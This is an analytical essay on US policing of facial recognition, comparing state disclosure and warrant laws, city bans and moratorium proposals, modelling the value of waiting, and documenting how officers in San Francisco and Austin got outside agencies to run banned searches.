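In February 2023 a man robbed a phone shop in Rockville, Maryland, of about $200 and punched the sales clerk in the face. A detective took a still from the shop's cameras, and a facial recognition search led police to Craig Johnson. In one day, they watched Johnson's house, searched it and arrested him. He then spent a year in jail awaiting trial. Eight days before the trial, prosecutors told the defense about the facial recognition search. They could produce only a three-page email and said they did not know which program the police had used.

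A jury convicted Johnson, but an appellate court reversed the conviction in August 2025. Writing for the court in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, Nazarian (2025) reasoned that postponing the trial would have been pointless because the state had nothing more to hand over. The court accepted "the power and opportunity AI tools can offer" but insisted that defendants be able to test the evidence (quoted in Berman, 2025, *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose*).

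Maryland's 2024 law came too late for Johnson's trial. It requires prosecutors to disclose that police used facial recognition, which systems and databases they searched, and every result "that led to further investigative action". Under that wording, if the software returns five people and detectives pursue only one, the defense is not clearly entitled to the other four names, the kind of information Willie Allen Lynch wanted in Florida.

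New Jersey's Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in June 2026. Police had run a facial recognition search on an Instagram photograph of a murder suspect, and one set of results ranked some candidates above Tybear Miles, the man they charged. *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the court unanimously ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools the police used and how, even if they do not plan to mention the search at trial. Defendants who want source code must first show a particular need for it.

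Utah's 2021 law requires less disclosure. Police must tell the prosecutor in writing about a facial recognition search, and the ordinary rules govern any further disclosure.

### Sending searches through one agency

Massachusetts police must send a written request for a facial recognition search to the registrar of motor vehicles, the State Police or the FBI. They also need a court order, except in emergencies or to identify the dead. For the order, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Facial recognition searches; requests; valid purposes; documentation; reporting; exceptions* requires only specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the information would be "relevant and material" to an investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

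The main attraction of this arrangement is the record it creates, because one agency usually requests the search and another runs it. The requesting department must also document each search every quarter, and the state publishes the details once a year. But the section contains no penalty. *House No. 4640*, a bill in the Massachusetts Legislature's 2025–26 session, would bar courts from admitting information that police obtained in violation of the section.

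An early draft of Montana's *Facial Recognition for Government Use Act* would have made police send every request to one unit in the state justice department. Legislators amended it to let local departments run their own searches and required them to report those searches, so the state relies on each department's reports instead of a central log.

### Tests, corroboration and reports

Accuracy tests apply before anyone runs a search, but Laperruque finds them in only two states, Colorado and Virginia. Virginia requires a system to score at least 98% true positives in NIST's tests, and the state approves the product, so a department cannot lawfully pick one that failed. A true positive means the software found the right person. The score does not measure how often the software returns the wrong person when the right one is not in the database, which is how innocent people end up as suspects.

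Seven states forbid police to arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone, and a judge can reject a warrant application that cites no other evidence. Laperruque considers the rule weak, since the match can still be nearly all the evidence. Robert Williams's 2024 settlement with Detroit goes further, requiring police to find other evidence before they put a matched person in a photo lineup and to use a different photograph from the one the software returned.

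Annual reporting rules differ mainly in what departments have to count. Maryland requires counts of searches, types of crime, possible matches and data breaches, along with the age, race and gender of the people involved. The Montana Legislature's *Audit -- reporting* (2025) requires the number of resulting arrests and convictions. Those figures would help a great deal in judging whether the searches are worthwhile, but Montana has had almost nothing to report.

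### How a surveillance oversight ordinance works

The state laws set conditions for facial recognition in advance, while a surveillance oversight ordinance leaves them to a city council. The ACLU began promoting a model version in 2016, and cities including Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco have passed ordinances of this type. The usual process has four stages:

1. **Impact report.** A department that wants a new technology, or a new use for an old one, describes what it does, where it would operate, what it costs, how it might affect civil rights and what the alternatives are. It also drafts a use policy.
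2. **Public hearing.** Residents can comment on the documents. In Oakland a citizens' privacy commission reviews them first, and in San Francisco a committee of city officials does.
3. **Council vote.** Elected members approve, amend or reject the policy. San Francisco's supervisors are supposed to approve only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the policy protects civil liberties.
4. **Annual review.** The department reports how it used the technology and what complaints it received, and the council can change or withdraw its approval.

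This is close to what Friedman and Ponomarenko proposed, and it is flexible, since a council can allow searches for murder suspects and refuse live scanning. It is also demanding for part-time politicians, who must judge technical documents that the department wrote. Departments usually must also submit policies for equipment they already own, and voting to remove a working system is harder than declining to buy one. The remedy for a breach is typically a lawsuit seeking a court order to comply.

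### One robbery photograph under three laws

Suppose a shop's camera records a usable image of a robber's face. Nobody recognizes it, and a detective wants to identify the robber.

| | Montana | Maryland | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the detective run a search? | Yes, because robbery is a listed crime | Yes, because robbery is a crime of violence | No |
| Who must approve it? | A judge, except in an emergency | Nobody outside the police | Nobody can |
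| Which databases? | The law does not list any | License photos and mugshots; others only under an agreement | None |
| What can a match do? | Add to other evidence | Support a warrant if independent evidence backs it, but not appear at trial | Nothing, unless it arrives unsolicited |
| What must the defendant learn? | That police used the technology | Systems, databases and results that police pursued | The ordinance does not say |
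| What if police break the rule? | Exclusion of evidence and damages | Exclusion with exceptions, and a suit to compel compliance | Court order and legal fees |

Montana and Maryland would probably both allow this search. The image shows a robbery, so a Montana judge would have little reason to refuse a warrant, and requiring one would mostly add delay and a paper record. But the detective should submit a still, because running the shop's whole recording through the software could be illegal. Montana forbids "continuous facial surveillance", which the Montana Legislature's *Definitions* section says includes scanning stored footage against a prepared list of faces.

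The results might differ if the robber has no license or mugshot. In Maryland, the search would then return nothing or lookalikes. The detective could try a commercial collection of scraped photographs only if the department had an agreement with the company about how it gathers images. Montana's law does not restrict the choice of database in this way, so a detective there might find the robber on social media. But a much larger collection contains many more lookalikes.

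Suppose the software returns a name and the shop clerk then picks that person from a photo array. Maryland police may not tell the clerk beforehand that the software chose the suspect, but the law does not specify whether the clerk's choice counts as "independently obtained evidence". For an innocent suspect, this may be the most important question in the case. The ACLU of Maryland's *MSP Developing Model Statewide Facial Recognition Policy* argues that the choice should not count, because even a false match will usually look very much like the culprit. Montana also requires other evidence but does not restrict what police tell the clerk.

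In San Francisco the detective has to rely on witnesses, fingerprints, phone records or a public appeal. If those fail, the robber may go free because of the ban. The one lawful way for the detective to get a match is for the department to circulate the image as a bulletin and for an officer elsewhere to run a search without being asked. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) allows trained staff to run such searches on other agencies' bulletins. San Francisco would have to log the tip, and a court might have to decide whether the bulletin amounted to a request for a search.

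The three laws differ much less if the suspect is a shoplifter rather than a robber. Neither state lists shoplifting, so the search would normally be illegal in all three places.

### Searches that nobody reports

Most of these rules depend on the police to report their own searches. A judge sees only the applications that officers file, and a prosecutor can disclose only the searches that detectives mention. In Maryland, departments also audit themselves.

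The published numbers do not show whether this trust is justified. The Montana Department of Justice's *Legislative Report Facial Recognition for Government Use Act* (2025) records no requests to the state's analysis unit and no reported use by any police agency between July 2024 and June 2025. Police may not have run any searches in that period, or they may have run some without reporting them.

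No Virginia police department had reported any use of facial recognition for 2023 or 2024, so the state surveyed them. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) found that 151 of 154 departments said they had not used the technology and three said they had. Two of the three had withheld their figures to protect ongoing investigations, as the law allows, and the other did not know it had to report. Use seems to have been rare, though the survey relied on the police to answer honestly, and the reporting system had missed every department that admitted to using the technology.

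A supporter of rules can reply that a ban has the same weakness, since officers who break a ban do not announce it either. That is true, but once someone finds the search, it is easier to recognize as a violation under a ban than under rules.

A better reply is to have somebody other than the searching officer keep the record. When the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security issued its first report under the law, it had received no quarterly reports from police departments, but the State Police knew of one request because it had come to them. The request did not meet the legal definition of a search, but the State Police still had a record of it. Vendors could keep such records too. Montana already requires companies that provide facial recognition to state agencies other than the police to report the warrants and court orders they receive and summarize an audit, but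 it does not require this of companies that serve the police.

Courts can also penalize the failure to disclose a search. In Johnson's case, prosecutors lost a conviction because they could not account for the search, and the judges did not accept ignorance as an excuse. But that remedy works only if there is a prosecution and the defense finds out about the search. Someone whom the police identify at a protest and never charge will receive no notice under any of these laws, and may never learn about the search.

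## The case for a temporary stop

In 2016 Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown Law, and two co-authors concluded that police facial recognition could benefit people if legislators regulated it. By May 2019 Garvie had read nearly 20,000 pages of government records and no longer thought rules would be enough. In *Statement of Clare Garvie* (2019), Garvie told a House committee that it was time to "hit the pause button".

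Some of the police practices in the records had little to do with the quality of the software. New York police looking for a beer thief thought the suspect resembled the actor Woody Harrelson, so they ran a search on a photograph of Harrelson. Chicago and Detroit had acquired systems designed to scan faces on 100 or more cameras, with little or no public notice and before legislators had decided what to allow.

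Garvie therefore wanted federal, state and local moratoria on police use of the technology until that decision was made. Some places could then ban it permanently, which Garvie thought they would be "amply justified" in doing, and others could write strict rules.

### Garvie's conditions

In an interview with VentureBeat the same month, Garvie described what should be in place before police could start again:

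- mandatory tests of accuracy and bias
- aggressive oversight by courts
- minimum standards for photographs, and no searches using sketches, altered images or celebrity lookalikes
- public reports on how police use the technology
- a chance for communities to say how they want to be policed

Garvie also wanted police and prosecutors to tell suspects and their lawyers about a search. Live scanning and searches of driver's license photographs would stay illegal.

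States have since adopted only parts of this list. Montana requires warrants but not accuracy tests, Virginia requires accuracy tests but not warrants, and Maryland and Massachusetts both let police search license photographs. The list also sets no maximum error rate, and no official has the job of certifying that court oversight has become aggressive enough. As a result, a police chief could claim after a year that the conditions had been met, and an activist could dispute that indefinitely.

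The best practical reason to stop first may be that it gives police a reason to accept rules. Police who already have the software lose something with each new rule, so they have reason to resist or delay, but under a moratorium they need the legislature to agree on rules before they can use it. Garvie thought police use was inevitable in the United States, and if so, a moratorium is mainly a way to get better terms.

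Mutale Nkonde, a policy analyst at the Data & Society Research Institute, told VentureBeat that testing during a moratorium could establish legal grounds for a ban. She wanted time to talk to the industry, and doubted that companies would put resources into a product with no market. Brian Hofer, the activist behind San Francisco's ordinance, wanted a permanent ban because he expected the software to become accurate and feared "perfect surveillance". A moratorium that ends once the software is accurate would end when Hofer's worry is most serious.

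Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed San Francisco's ban, compared the city to Cuba, where people still drive cars from the 1950s. He preferred a "go-slow approach" with audits and minimum performance standards. Those requirements overlap with Garvie's conditions, which means much of their disagreement is about what police may do until the standards exist.

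### The federal moratorium bill

Members of Congress have sought a federal stop of this kind since June 2020, when they announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act after news of Robert Williams's arrest. They reintroduced it in 2021, 2023 and September 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) sets out the terms in detail. Federal agencies may not "acquire, possess, access, or use" a biometric surveillance system in the United States, or use information from a system that somebody else runs. The bill covers recognition by voice and gait as well as by face, but not fingerprints. The prohibition gives way only to a later Act of Congress that describes:

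1. who may use the system, which biometric they may use, for what purposes, and which uses remain forbidden
2. how agencies must store, share and keep track of the information
3. audits and minimum accuracy standards, with accuracy rates by gender, skin color and age
4. protections for due process, privacy, free speech and equal treatment
5. how the government will make agencies comply

A moratorium bill in the Massachusetts Legislature used almost the same list. The list names topics but sets few minimum requirements. Congress could satisfy it, but not Garvie's conditions, with a statute that allowed live scanning at every airport, as long as the statute described the scanning and included audits and protections of some sort.

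The list also cannot bind a later Congress, which could pass a weaker authorization that explicitly overrides the earlier law. In practice, the list would stop agencies from treating a vague clause in a spending bill as permission. Vice's *Congress Introduces a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition Indefinitely* called the proposal a total ban that only Congress can lift, which fairly describes nearly any federal ban. This proposal is a moratorium because it specifies what should replace the ban.

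The bill also lets NIST keep testing commercial systems, so research on accuracy could continue. It withholds federal Byrne program grants, which fund state and local police, from governments without a similar prohibition. Cities could still use facial recognition if they gave up the grants.

The 2026 version keeps the main features, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Courts could not admit evidence obtained in violation of the ban, and affected people and state attorneys general could sue. The bill's sponsors pointed to a phone app that immigration and border officers use to identify people.

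Several of them had gone further in February with a bill that applied only to ICE and CBP. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) describes an outright ban that would also make the agencies delete the data they had collected for biometric identification. The 2021 moratorium text doesn't require deletion. Omitting this requirement makes sense for a stop that may end, since an agency that keeps its photographs can restart quickly, but it also leaves most of the surveillance equipment in place.

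### What ends the stop

Three technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020. Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020) reports that Amazon stopped for one year, Microsoft stopped pending a national law, and IBM left the business. Legislators have proposed stops that end on a set date, when a law passes, or after a particular finding, such as the result of an audit.

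| What ends the stop | Example | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Amazon's one-year halt | Use can resume |
| A finding | A bill to halt some Homeland Security contracts until public audits | The stop continues |
| A new statute | The federal moratorium bill | The stop continues and works like a ban |

An end date on a ban gives legislators a deadline, but opponents of regulation can wait for the ban to expire. California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras lapsed this way.

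If a moratorium is to last until a particular finding is made, someone has to choose the right question. VentureBeat reports that in 2019 legislators in Massachusetts and Washington were considering moratoria that would last until the software could reliably recognize all Americans. The best algorithms have since become very accurate on good photographs, so such a moratorium might have ended before anyone dealt with secret searches or the scanning of protests. The Homeland Security bill calls for public audits and reports, which could at least cover what officials do with the technology. LegiScan's *DHS Surveillance Technology Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as in subcommittee since July. A New York State Senate bill would forbid police use until more research shows whether to authorize it, and on what terms.

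A temporary ban is best protected when only a new statute can end it, because opponents then have to assemble a majority, but the legislature may never pass that statute. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Recognizing the Threats* (2021) supported the proposed federal moratorium and noted that members of both parties seemed to agree on the danger, but asked what, "if anything", Congress would do. By September 2026 Congress had passed neither the moratorium nor the comprehensive rules that were supposed to end it.

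### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists once paused some of their research and lifted the pause within a year. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter about the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms and copying it in bacteria. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

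Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, while some experiments would remain off limits. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

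By February 1975, the scientists had worked out how to do the experiments in a way that would limit any damage, though they did not yet know whether the experiments were dangerous. Better evidence came later, from work that the guidelines allowed. In 1979, for example, researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, tested in a high-containment laboratory, were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

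In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work proceed under the federal guidelines with a few additions, and the council adopted this as an ordinance in February 1977. Garvie wants communities to have a say before a technology goes ahead, which is quite close to what happened in Cambridge.

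The precedent is weaker support for a temporary stop on police use of facial recognition. The people who called for the 1974 pause were leading researchers in the field, relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on federal grants. There are thousands of police departments, and the people asking them to stop are outsiders. Experiments can show whether a bacterium infects mice, but not whether a future mayor will use a camera network against political opponents. The organizers at Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which helped them agree. A facial recognition moratorium that considered only accuracy would likewise leave out its hardest questions.

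### The value of waiting

Economists worked out a general argument for waiting in the same year as Berg's letter. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. A society that preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot undo development. If people will know more next year, keeping the choice open has value even to someone who does not mind risk. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who treat the average of uncertain outcomes as if it were certain will choose the irreversible course too often.

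The extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. Senator Ed Markey made a political version of the argument in 2021, when he warned of systems "becoming irreversibly imbedded in our society", as IAPP's *US lawmakers reintroduce bill on biometric surveillance moratorium* reports.

A small model with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Police can use facial recognition in two periods, and each period of use brings a benefit *b* of 10. With probability *p* = 0.2 the technology is harmful, and using it in the second period then causes a harm *H* of 100. Nobody knows at the start whether it is harmful.

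Suppose society deploys it under rules at once. Using it for one period reveals the truth. If it is harmful, society tries to withdraw it and succeeds with probability *q*. The expected value of deploying is:

*b* + (1 − *p*)*b* + *p*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *H*)

The first term is the benefit in period one, which is 10. The second is the expected benefit in period two from a harmless technology, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The last term covers a harmful technology that society fails to withdraw, which has a probability of 0.2 × (1 − *q*). Society then gets a benefit of 10 and a harm of 100, a net loss of 90. A successful withdrawal adds nothing in period two. The total is 10 + 8 − 18(1 − *q*), or 18*q*.

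Suppose instead that society waits. It gets nothing in period one, and with probability *s* it learns during the stop whether the technology is harmful. If it learns that the technology is harmless, it deploys the technology and gets 10. If it learns that the technology is harmful, it doesn't deploy. It also doesn't deploy if it learns nothing, because deploying in period two would then be worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 on average. So the value of waiting is *s*(1 − *p*)*b*, or 8*s*.

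Rules are better than waiting if 18*q* is greater than 8*s*, which means *q* must exceed about 0.44*s*. If a stop is certain to reveal the truth (*s* = 1), waiting is worth 8, and rules are better only if withdrawal has more than about a 44% chance of succeeding. If a stop has an even chance of revealing the truth (*s* = 0.5), waiting is worth 4, and rules are better if that chance is above about 22%.

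The option value of waiting is easiest to see when withdrawal never works. Deploying is then worth 0, the same as a permanent ban, so someone who considers only those two choices would be indifferent. Waiting is worth up to 8 because society can use what it learns before deciding. As *q*, the chance that withdrawal works, rises, this advantage shrinks and the benefit lost in period one matters more. Most of the dispute over whether rules entrench facial recognition is about how high *q* is.

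*s* also depends on who stops. A single city that stops can learn a good deal by watching cities that continue. A national moratorium leaves fewer places to watch. NIST could still test the software, but its tests would not show whether officers follow a warrant rule or treat a match as proof.

The value of a stop also depends on how it ends. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the stop ends on a fixed date, after which police start using the technology whether or not anyone has learned anything. Half the time society is informed, which is worth 8 on average, and half the time it deploys blindly, which is worth −10. The average is −1, which is worse than deploying under rules even if withdrawal never works. A stop that only a new statute can end avoids blind deployment, but Congress may fail to act on good news. If it acts only half the time, the value of waiting falls from 4 to 2.

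### What the model leaves out

The model assumes no harm in period one, but society learns that a technology is harmful partly by seeing it harm people, as happened with Robert Williams's arrest. Suppose a harmful technology also causes harm of 20 in period one. This lowers the average payoff from deploying by another 0.2 × 20 = 4. The table shows how much that changes the answer, and what happens if the later harm is 150 instead.

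| Assumption | *q* needed if *s* = 1 | *q* needed if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Additional harm of 20 in period one | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Harm of 150 in period two | 0.64 | 0.50 |

If the harm *H* is 150, even a permanent ban has a better expected outcome than rules when *q* is below about 0.36. Someone who expects oppression on the scale that Hartzog and Selinger describe would choose a much larger *H* and a low *q*, and would doubt that any amount of study could settle the matter. Under those assumptions, a ban is the better choice in the model, and there is little to gain from calling it temporary.

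Another generous assumption is that using the technology reveals the truth. In 2016, Georgetown researchers asked the New York police for their facial recognition records. The department said it had none, although it had used the software since 2011. After two years in court, it had turned over 3,700 pages. If deployment reveals the truth only half the time, the chance of a successful withdrawal is halved.

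The model also assumes that a stop ends police use of facial recognition. If officers ask other agencies to run searches for them, some of the harm continues. Society also learns less from these searches than it would from lawful use, because officers have reason to hide them.

Finally, the model adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it ignores who bears them. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, so that rules are worth 9 (expected benefits of 19 minus expected harm of 10) and waiting is worth 8. If two neighborhoods share the benefits equally and one of them suffers all the harm, that neighborhood ends up with −0.5 and the other with 9.5. Waiting would give each of them 4. The neighborhood that bears the harm would much rather wait, even though rules produce the larger total. This is a serious omission for facial recognition, since much of the case against it concerns who gets searched.

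### Slow adoption instead of a stop

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast to adopt a new technology, a less abrupt choice than whether to stop it. In their model, written with generative AI in mind, the technology makes many sectors more productive but could also cause a disaster through misuse. After a disaster, some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it. Society learns about the risk over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

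"Regulating Transformative Technologies", by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, finds that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, rapid improvement increases both the benefits and the harm a mistake could do. The paper also finds that companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage, and that applying the same restriction to every sector generally does not fully correct this.

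The two-period model cannot produce gradual adoption as a result because it allows only full deployment or none. For facial recognition, this might mean identifying dead people first, then allowing searches for murder suspects under a warrant, and leaving live scanning until much later, if ever. Society would get some of the benefit in period one and could learn from real use without exposing everyone to the most dangerous kind.

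That works only if each step is easy to reverse. Hartzog objects to benign uses because they accustom people to the technology. A department that runs a few permitted searches also buys software, trains staff and comes to rely on the results. If *q* falls with every step, a society that adopts facial recognition gradually may not learn that it is harmful until withdrawal has become unlikely.

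## Do bans hold?

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition took effect in July 2019, and within a year one of the city's officers had broken it. The case for waiting and the case for a ban both depend on the searches actually stopping. Even if police comply fully, legislators can repeal a ban, let it lapse or add exceptions.

### Five searches in San Francisco

MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that police in San Francisco and Austin, two of the largest cities with bans, had asked police elsewhere to run facial recognition searches for them. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) had admitted to the city's supervisors in February 2023, in an addendum to its annual surveillance report, that two officers had made such requests. Brian Hofer's nonprofit, Secure Justice, gave the addendum to the Post.

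| Date of request | Crime under investigation | Agency asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2020 | Robbery | Fusion center | No match |
| May 28, 2020 | A robbery and a separate assault | Fusion center | No match for either |
| June 17, 2021 | Stabbing | Fusion center | No match |
| June 23, 2021 | The same stabbing | Daly City police | No match |

A fusion center is an office where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. The department counted four requests and the Post counted five searches, evidently because the officer sent photographs from two crimes on May 28.

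The officer who made the 2020 requests had a partial excuse, since the department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, fourteen months after the ban took effect. The other officer had no such excuse. In January 2021 the department notified everyone by bulletin that getting facial recognition results from outside agencies was unlawful, and the officer requested two searches that June. Neither search helped, but a San Francisco officer recognized the suspect after three alerts with the person's picture, and prosecutors brought charges.

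The department's internal affairs division investigated the first officer's requests, and the Department of Police Accountability, a separate civilian agency, investigated the second officer's. A police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, told the Post that the searches had violated the ordinance, that the department had not authorized them, and that the city had imposed no consequences on the department. He would not say whether either officer had been disciplined.

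Every request on the list had already led to an investigation. That suggests the department wrote down the cases it knew about, and did not go through its officers' email looking for others. Techdirt's *To The Surprise Of Absolutely No One, Cops Under Facial Recognition Bans* argues that the known searches are most likely an undercount, because police seldom mention the technology even where it is legal. (It also reports that nobody investigated the San Francisco searches, which the addendum contradicts.)

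All five searches on the list failed, which could plausibly have happened by chance. If a search has a 25% chance of producing a possible match, as in New York's figures, five in a row will fail about 24% of the time. The failures are therefore only weak evidence that officers had more reason to hide the searches that worked.

The addendum also covers only requests, so it omits unrequested matches. The Markup describes one from 2020, when San Francisco police circulated a photograph of someone suspected of firing a gun and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a fusion center, replied with a name from its facial recognition software. The police said that several officers had already recognized the suspect, and that they could not use such an identification in future.

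Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the Post that the police commonly used such bulletins to get searches they could deny requesting. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the center runs a facial recognition search whenever it receives an identification request. So a bulletin that reaches NCRIC leads to a search whether or not the officer who sent it wanted one. The San Francisco Administrative Code excuses only results that the department did not "request or solicit", and it is hard to say that officers who know what NCRIC does with a bulletin did not solicit the search.

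### Thirteen results in Austin

Austin's city council banned facial recognition in June 2020, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Like San Francisco's ordinance, the ban covers information obtained from the technology. It makes an exception for imminent danger, but the city manager must approve each use.

Austin's police did not disclose their breaches, which MacMillan found in emails, some obtained through public records requests and others leaked anonymously. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, to run facial recognition searches at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for them.

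One Leander officer with access to Clearview AI ran most of the searches. An Austin detective wrote to the officer that the robbery unit had made the referral, so at least some of the detective's colleagues knew of the arrangement. Clearview forbids police customers to share their access with other agencies, but the officer could paste the results into an email.

Some of these searches seem to have worked. One Austin officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photographs, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search, in August 2023, identified a 20-year-old man as a suspect in the armed robbery of a convenience store. He says he is innocent, while prosecutors say he has the same hand tattoo as the robber and appeared in a video wearing the same clothes. Both men were awaiting trial when the Post published its article.

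The Austin police said that nobody in the department or the city had authorized the searches and that they would review the cases. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* cites a city statement that investigations were under way. In February 2026 the council unanimously passed the TRUST Act, a framework for regulating the city's surveillance technology, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* (2026). Every member of the public who spoke about the act that day supported it.

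### What a low count can mean

Whether five searches and thirteen results are few depends on how many there would have been without a ban. New York, a city of about 8.4 million, had 9,850 requests in 2019. The Massachusetts State Police, in a state of seven million, had 45 requests in 13 months under rules. The table scales both rates to the populations of San Francisco (about 870,000) and Austin (about 970,000). It covers the 43 months from the start of San Francisco's ban to the addendum, and the 21 months of the Austin emails.

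| | Known searches or results | Expected at the Massachusetts rate | Expected at the New York rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 43 months | 5 | 18 | 3,600 |
| Austin, 21 months | 13 | 10 | 2,000 |

Compared with New York, both bans look successful. If San Francisco's police had searched as often as New York's, only about one in 700 of their searches would have come to light. Officers can hide some searches, but hiding thousands would require a great many people in several agencies to stay silent.

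Bans look much less effective when compared with Massachusetts's rules. Austin's police, under a ban, received about as many results as would be expected if they had been searching legally under those rules. San Francisco's known total is lower, but if three out of four searches stayed hidden, the difference would nearly disappear. The Massachusetts figure is probably low, since it omits requests that went to the registrar of motor vehicles or the FBI, and seven of Austin's thirteen results may have been unsolicited. Still, the counts are good evidence that a ban prevents a program on New York's scale, but they do little to show that it achieves more than strict rules would.

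New York may also be a poor comparison, because its police have a dedicated facial recognition unit and nobody knows whether San Francisco or Austin would have built one without a ban.

The kind of search matters as well as the number. In the summer of 2020 San Francisco police watched the protests over George Floyd's murder through hundreds of private cameras. ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the ban with keeping them from scanning the footage for faces. The ACLU campaigned for the ban and is not a neutral judge of it, but if it is right, the ban held in the situation its supporters feared most, in the same months that an officer was breaking it to solve robberies. A few emails to a fusion center are a much less serious breach than identifying a crowd of protesters would have been.

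A ban also leaves a city without its own search log, one of the better ways to find out what police do. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that San Francisco's police audited their network of license plate cameras in May 2026 and found that NCRIC had made 299 improper queries for federal and out-of-state agencies in about a year, or 0.005% of all queries. The police could find these because their own system kept a log. When an officer has another agency search for a face, the log, if there is one, belongs to that agency. To check its ban properly, a city would need its neighbors' search records, which it has no power to demand.

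### Ways around a city ban

Some of the gaps are in the laws themselves. When The Markup examined 17 bans in 2021, officials in six cities said their police might still get facial recognition information through someone else. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not affect databases and technology that another government entity operates, and the bans in Boston, Alameda and Madison, Wisconsin, have similar wording. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh council member, voted for the ban under protest. He called the bill "window dressing" and told his colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania.

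A facial recognition search that Pittsburgh police make through the state may be lawful, whereas the same request in San Francisco would breach the city's ban. Counting violations therefore makes Pittsburgh's ban look stronger than it is.

Police may read an exception into a ban that doesn't contain one. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup that the department could use facial recognition results from outside agencies and from businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law forbids spending any resources on the technology, including officers' time, and has no exceptions. In nearby Easthampton, the police thought they could accept results from other agencies but not from businesses.

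San Francisco and Austin banned information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself, but their officers still asked police in Daly City and Leander to run searches. Neither city can give orders to a neighboring police force. A state law could bind both the officer who requests a search and the officer who runs it, which is a serious advantage of legislating at the state level.

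Regional centers are harder for a city's ban to cover because several governments run them together. Sena believes San Francisco's ban does not apply to NCRIC because the center is a partnership of federal, state and local departments. Sena told the Post that the center was not trying to make anyone violate a policy but would not withhold a possible lead in a murder.

Neither states nor cities can ban federal agencies from using facial recognition. An assistant city manager in Alameda testified that during a crime spree the city might benefit from the FBI's software without paying for it or directly seeking it. Congress could prevent this, and the proposed federal moratorium would partly do so.

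San Francisco's ban never covered private businesses and their cameras, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal noted when the city passed it. A store can run its own facial recognition, decide that a customer is a known shoplifter and call the police, who may never learn how the store made the identification. Ousmane Bah, a New York teenager, alleged in a lawsuit that this had happened to him. According to the suit, the officers who arrested Bah quickly realized they had the wrong person and blamed a system that Apple and its security contractor used. Apple has denied using facial recognition in its stores. Madison's police said they could use results from businesses despite the city's ban. Of the laws The Markup examined, only the one in Portland, Oregon, applied to businesses as well as the government.

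A city ban therefore mostly keeps the city's police from building their own system. They can't buy the software, train a unit to use it or connect it to the city's cameras, so an officer who wants a search has to ask someone outside the department for a favor. Such requests are slow and leave a trail of emails, which may be why the known searches number in the dozens at most. The bans seem to have worked fairly well against Hartzog and Selinger's main worry, that searching becomes effortless.

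### After San Francisco's breaches

After the five searches became public, enforcing San Francisco's ban depended on someone being willing to sue, and Secure Justice did so in July 2024. Its suit over the outside searches also alleges that the police left several of them out of their annual reports (KALW 2024) and refused for four years to submit use policies for 42 surveillance technologies (Biometric Update). The case was still open in the fall of 2025, according to the Voice of San Francisco.

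EFF and the ACLU lost an earlier suit over the police's use of the private cameras at the 2020 protests, both in the trial court and on appeal. The suit concerned the approval process for surveillance technology, so it did not test the ban, but it suggests that a plaintiff who finds an apparent violation cannot count on winning.

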